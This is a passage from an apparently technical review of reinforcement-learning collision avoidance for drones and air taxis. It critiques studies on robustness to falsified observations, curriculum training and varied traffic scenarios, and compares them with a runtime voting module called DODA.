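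Zongo and colleagues don't specify which critic they used to compute the attacks during the tests. If they used the ordinary policy's critic, the new policy had already trained against that attack, which targeted another network's weaknesses. An attack computed from the new policy's own critic might have done more damage.

### What the bound on lost safety covers

Zongo and colleagues also prove a bound on how much expected reward false observations can cost:

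$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the total future reward, and $B$ limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities on true and false observations. For a given $B$, doubling the share of false observations doubles the bound.

The bound is useful only if $B$ is small. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 60% and 40% on the true observation, and 50% each on the false one. The divergence is about 0.02. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.35$, the formula then limits the loss to about 7 times $Q_{\max}$. But total reward always lies between $-Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$, so no loss can exceed twice $Q_{\max}$. At this level of corruption, the bound is tighter than that only if $B$ is below about 0.0017, which for two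 equally likely actions means their probabilities shift by less than 3 percentage points. Zongo and colleagues don't report the value of $B$ that training achieved.

The bound also concerns average reward and doesn't limit the number of collisions. The evidence for safety therefore comes from the simulations.

In those simulations, each false observation was independent of the last. At $R = 0.35$, a drone receives accurate data in about two of every three seconds, and the chance of ten false observations in a row is about 1 in 36,000. A real attacker would more likely take over a receiver and slowly and steadily move the reported position away from the true one. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink under such attacks.

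They also acknowledge that they compared their method only with ordinary training. Adding random noise to observations during training is a simpler alternative that might have achieved some of the same gain, and it is the closest training equivalent of DODA's noisy inputs.

### Building up the attack in stages

In *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) looked for training that would also help against attacks of a different kind. (This is Weisi Guo of Cranfield University, not the Guo who developed DODA.) Their simulated drone flies to a target among moving obstacles. They trained it first while a second policy interfered with its actions, then while they falsified its observations more and more strongly. Training that gets harder step by step is called a *curriculum*.

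At each stage, the method compares the critic's *temporal-difference errors* with those from the previous stage. Each error is the difference between the critic's estimate for one state and the sum of the reward that followed and its estimate for the next state. Training adjusts the critic until the two sets of errors have similar distributions, so that its estimates don't drift as the attacks get stronger.

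The program measures the difference by sorting both sets and averaging the gaps between entries in the same position. If the earlier errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the new ones are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.2. Sorting discards which state each error came from, so two sets can match perfectly even if the critic's largest errors now occur close to obstacles instead of far from them.

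Panda and colleagues report that their new policy earned up to 15% more total reward and had over 30% fewer conflicts than policies from standard and robust training, under attacks on the inputs and false satellite positions. In a later version of the study, when the drone's reported position was off by a constant amount, the drone almost always reached its target within 500 steps with the new policy, but almost never did with several policies from other robust training methods. However, reaching the target is not a measure of safety, and most failures probably came from running out of time.

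The ordinary policy, which had no robust training, performed better under the constant error than several of the robustly trained policies. Training against one kind of false data can therefore be useless or even harmful against another.

The new policy never trained with a constant position error, but Panda and colleagues chose it using a test with one. They saved versions from three stages of the curriculum and kept the one that avoided collisions most reliably in that test, which had eight obstacles. The later results under constant errors may therefore be somewhat too good. The policy also had the best results under a gradual attack that made obstacles seem further away, which is better evidence that the method generalises.

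The curriculum took 2.35 hours on one computer. The attacks had to grow in small steps. Steps of 0.25 gave higher rewards than steps of 1 or 2, which made the policy too cautious.

### More traffic scenarios on the same routes

Varying the traffic helped less in a simulation of air taxis over Austin, Texas. In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM via A Unified Reinforcement Learning*, Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025) used D2MAV-A's network to choose among five altitudes from 1,000 to 3,000 feet. They kept the routes between ten landing sites fixed and created 20 traffic scenarios with different departure times and numbers of aircraft per route. They trained policies on some scenarios and tested them on the rest. A loss of separation means that two aircraft are less than 150 metres apart.

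| Training scenarios | Losses per run in training scenarios | Losses per run in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 15 | 1.37 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 1.02 | – |

Murthy and colleagues conclude that the gap between results in training scenarios and in new ones becomes negligible when a policy is trained on 10 or more scenarios. But the policy trained on a single scenario had the lowest, and so best, average in new scenarios. Compared with it, the policies trained on 10 or more had a smaller gap because they did worse in their training scenarios, not because they did better in new ones.

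These differences are all small compared with the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about 1.5. Several of the averages are consistent with 47 or 48 test runs. With so few runs, two averages would have to differ by about 0.6 to be distinguishable at 95% confidence, and none of the gaps between training and new scenarios is that large. The test sets probably differed too, since training on 15 scenarios leaves only five others for testing.

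More varied training might still help, despite these results. The CoinRun policies of Cobbe and colleagues needed far more than 20 levels to do well on new ones. The Austin scenarios also shared the same routes, so a single scenario contained most of the crossings a policy would face later.

A simple rule kept the taxis apart better than a learned policy did, by letting one stream of traffic through each intersection at a time while the others hovered outside. Across the 20 scenarios, the rule had no losses of separation, while the learned policy, which also took account of noise, averaged 4.3 per run. The rule made trips about 9% longer, with an average of 93 seconds spent hovering. It needs no training and works for any arrangement of traffic, but only for aircraft that can hover.

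### Training compared with a module

No experiment compares varied training directly with DODA. Aziz and Wei tested hovering aircraft that decide every second, while Guo and colleagues tested jets that decide every 12 seconds. The two studies' scores also measure different events, so their results can't show which approach is safer.

Training a policy for a change depends on someone foreseeing that change, at least roughly. There is no reason to expect a policy trained on random crossings to cope with false positions, and Zongo and colleagues trained their policy on only one route layout. Details matter even within one type of change, since several robust policies failed under a constant position error. DODA can be used without knowing which routes will change, although someone still has to choose the size of its noise.

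The module also depends on the policy, because a vote among the policy's outputs preserves any mistake the policy makes consistently. Varied training can correct such mistakes because the policy loses reward each time it makes them. But when a trained policy already makes such a mistake and the sector has changed that day, only the module is available.

The drone's curriculum and D2MAV-A's retraining both take only hours, so saving training time is a fairly weak reason to add a safety module. Approval takes longer, but an operator can seek it once for a policy trained on many layouts, before any layout changes.

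DODA's gains might also shrink with a better policy, because the policy it was tested with had trained on a single layout. A policy trained on thousands of random crossings should make fewer mistakes for DODA's vote to correct, while the module's noise could still turn some good decisions into bad ones.

### Using both

No published study seems to add DODA, or a similar vote, to a separation policy trained on varied layouts. However, some of the studies described earlier combine training with other runtime methods. Xu and colleagues and Choi and colleagues use action filters, and Kumar and colleagues use smoothing noise.

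In Wu and colleagues' Freeway experiments, smoothing mainly helped policies trained for robustness, which is a reason to expect varied training and a vote to work better together. Training D2MAV-A with DODA's noise and dropout masks switched on might have a similar effect, and it would give the dropout passes the Bayesian basis they may now lack.

Combining robust training with a runtime filter can also make a drone too cautious. Suppose a policy slows the drone down when the gap is below 170 metres, and positions can be wrong by a total of 84 metres. Training against false positions might teach it to slow down at a reported gap of 254 metres. If a runtime filter then subtracts another 84 metres from every gap, the drone slows down at 338 metres and may hold up the traffic behind it. Zongo and Wei tested their filter only on a policy trained with accurate positions, so it is unknown how it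 would work with the robust policy.

A direct test would be to train one D2MAV-A policy in sector A and another on random crossings, then run both in sectors B, C and D, with and without DODA. Both policies could be trained within a day. If DODA helped only the policy trained in sector A, varied training could replace it for new layouts. If it also helped the policy trained on random crossings, there would be a case for using DODA and varied training together.
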